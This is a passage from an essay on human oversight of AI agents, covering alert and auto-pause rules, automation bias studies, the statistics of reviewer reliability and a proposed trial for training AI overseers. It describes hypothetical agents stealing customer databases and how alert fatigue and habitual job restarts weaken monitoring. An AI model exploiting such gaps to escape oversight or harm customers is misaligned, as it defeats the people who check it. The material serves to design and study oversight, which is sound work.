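Moving from the second rule to the third would catch about one extra real problem every four years but would add more than 400 hours of delay a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the problem could be. If every alert pauses a job, she may also learn to resume jobs without reading the log.

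Pausing the agent gives the operator time, but she must still decide what to do. If she mistakes a database theft for harmless activity and restarts the agent, the theft will continue. The pause rule also needs exceptions for jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a customer database. She should practise those exceptions separately, along with restarting jobs safely, because Hawaii's officers could send a missile alert within minutes but had no procedure for correcting a false one.

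### Training or a better-designed job?

Gaube and colleagues say people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent. On this view, training cannot fix a badly designed monitoring job. For example, no course would enable one person to read 10,000 alerts a week. Training could even do harm if it persuades managers that an impossible job is safe.

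Changes to the job can address some of these problems directly. Shorter monitoring periods help when attention declines over time. European Union rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing before a break. Such a limit would probably matter less for someone who reads forty alerts spread across a day than for someone who watches a live screen.

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 16 percent of real problems independently, both will miss only about 2.5 percent. But if half of the problems each one misses are ones neither can recognise, both will miss nearly 9 percent. If either reviewer can stop a job, together they will stop up to 29 percent of harmless jobs, compared with 16 percent for one reviewer.

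Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested two-person crews in "Automation Bias and Errors" (2000). The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. An employer could make two reviewers more independent by having them decide separately and giving them different information.

With automatic pausing, the first action doesn't have to wait for the reviewer, which matters most when damage can happen in seconds. It cannot help with a failure the monitor misses. Wrongly pausing thousands of harmless jobs would also be disruptive, and the reviewer might start releasing paused jobs by habit.

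Reducing false alerts may help more than considerable training. In the earlier example of a better monitor, removing nine-tenths of the harmless alerts raised the share of real problems she caught from 13 to 32 percent. Training would have to raise her d′ from 2 to about 2.7 to achieve the same improvement. However, the filter must keep the real alerts, and she may not see its mistakes.

Supporters of training can reply that most of these changes still leave the hardest decision to a person. Someone has to decide whether to restart the agent after an automatic pause, and designers cannot rely on a filter to recognise a failure they never imagined. Training can improve such decisions. Most of the pilots who had practised with varied failures landed safely after a new combination of failures. Skitka and colleagues' study supports both positions, because training people about automation bias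 reduced how often they followed wrong advice but not how often they missed unreported problems.

Employers should find out why overseers fail before choosing a remedy. If an overseer never opened the log, a lighter workload or better alerts may help. If she read it carefully but misunderstood it, she probably needs training or clearer information. If she understood it but lacked permission to act, she needs that permission. In most workplaces it makes sense to remove impossible demands first, because otherwise the training results will reflect the workload more than the course.

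### How many successes would prove reliability?

A perfect record on a few tests proves little. If a reviewer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she passes *n* independent tests without a miss is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a trainee misses none of *n* test alerts, the highest miss rate compatible with that record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about 3/*n*, unless *n* is very small. At that rate, she would have a 5 percent chance of a perfect record. After 30 perfect tests, her miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a miss, or about 475 in total if she misses one.

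Nobody can quickly prove that one person is highly reliable at responding to rare events. At one test a month, 300 tests would take 25 years. An employer could test that person every working day and finish in a little over a year, but alerts that need action would then no longer be rare.

Testing a large group is faster. An employer with 100 reviewers could test each of them three times in a year. But a person who misses one test is more likely to miss another, so the 300 results would not be independent. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the employer would need about 480 tests to get as much information as 300 independent ones. The result would also be a group average, so a group with a miss rate below 1 percent could still include one person who misses nearly every alert.

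### A trial for AI overseers

Comparing two training designs requires fewer people than proving near-perfect reliability. Researchers could recruit 120 people who already review AI alerts and randomly assign half to an ordinary course of frequent, announced exercises. The other half would spend the same time on varied cases, monitor failures and practice under pressure, followed by short refreshers. Within each group, half would work with the usual alert system and half with one that automatically pauses suspicious agents. If the effects of the course and the pausing system don't depend on each other, researchers could use all 120 people to test each one.

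Everyone would then do normal work for three to twelve months. Researchers would randomly choose when each person received a realistic, unannounced alert, to measure how performance changed with time since the course. The alert would appear only on the reviewer's screen, so no agent would delete anything. A supervisor would end the test if a real problem appeared. Reviewers would agree at the start that tests might happen, but they would not know when or how many.

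Researchers should score three things separately:

- **Detection:** whether she opened the log and noticed the evidence.
- **Judgement:** whether she identified the problem and chose the right action.
- **Time:** how long she took to make the agent safe, compared with a deadline set beforehand.

The people who score the responses should not know which course each reviewer took. The trial would also need unusual but harmless alerts, to show whether a course had just taught people to stop everything. Some tests should contain a failure that raises no alert. Researchers would have to analyse these tests separately and recruit more participants to draw firm conclusions from them.

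With one alert per person, 60 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 90 percent from one of 70 percent. Distinguishing 90 from 80 percent would take about 200 in each group. Few companies have that many overseers, so several would probably have to run the trial together. They would also need several versions of the alert, because colleagues would talk about it and it would soon stop surprising people.

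Such a trial would come closer to real stakes than most laboratory studies. A reviewer who believes the alert is real may think for several minutes that customers' records depend on her. But she knows that tests happen, and may suspect one just when the evidence looks most alarming. Researchers could ask afterwards whether she thought the alert was real, though people may misremember their doubts once they know the answer.

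The trial would still not show how people behave when a crisis lasts all night, when their first decision has already caused harm or when thousands of lives may be at risk. Researchers could not ethically make someone believe they were in such a situation for long, and they could not plant a failure that nobody has thought of. To learn whether the results apply to real crises, companies would have to record whether people detected the problem, how they judged it and how long they took, using the same measures as the trial. They could then compare those records with the same people's test results. Real problems are rare and disasters far rarer, so the comparison could take many years even if companies shared their data.
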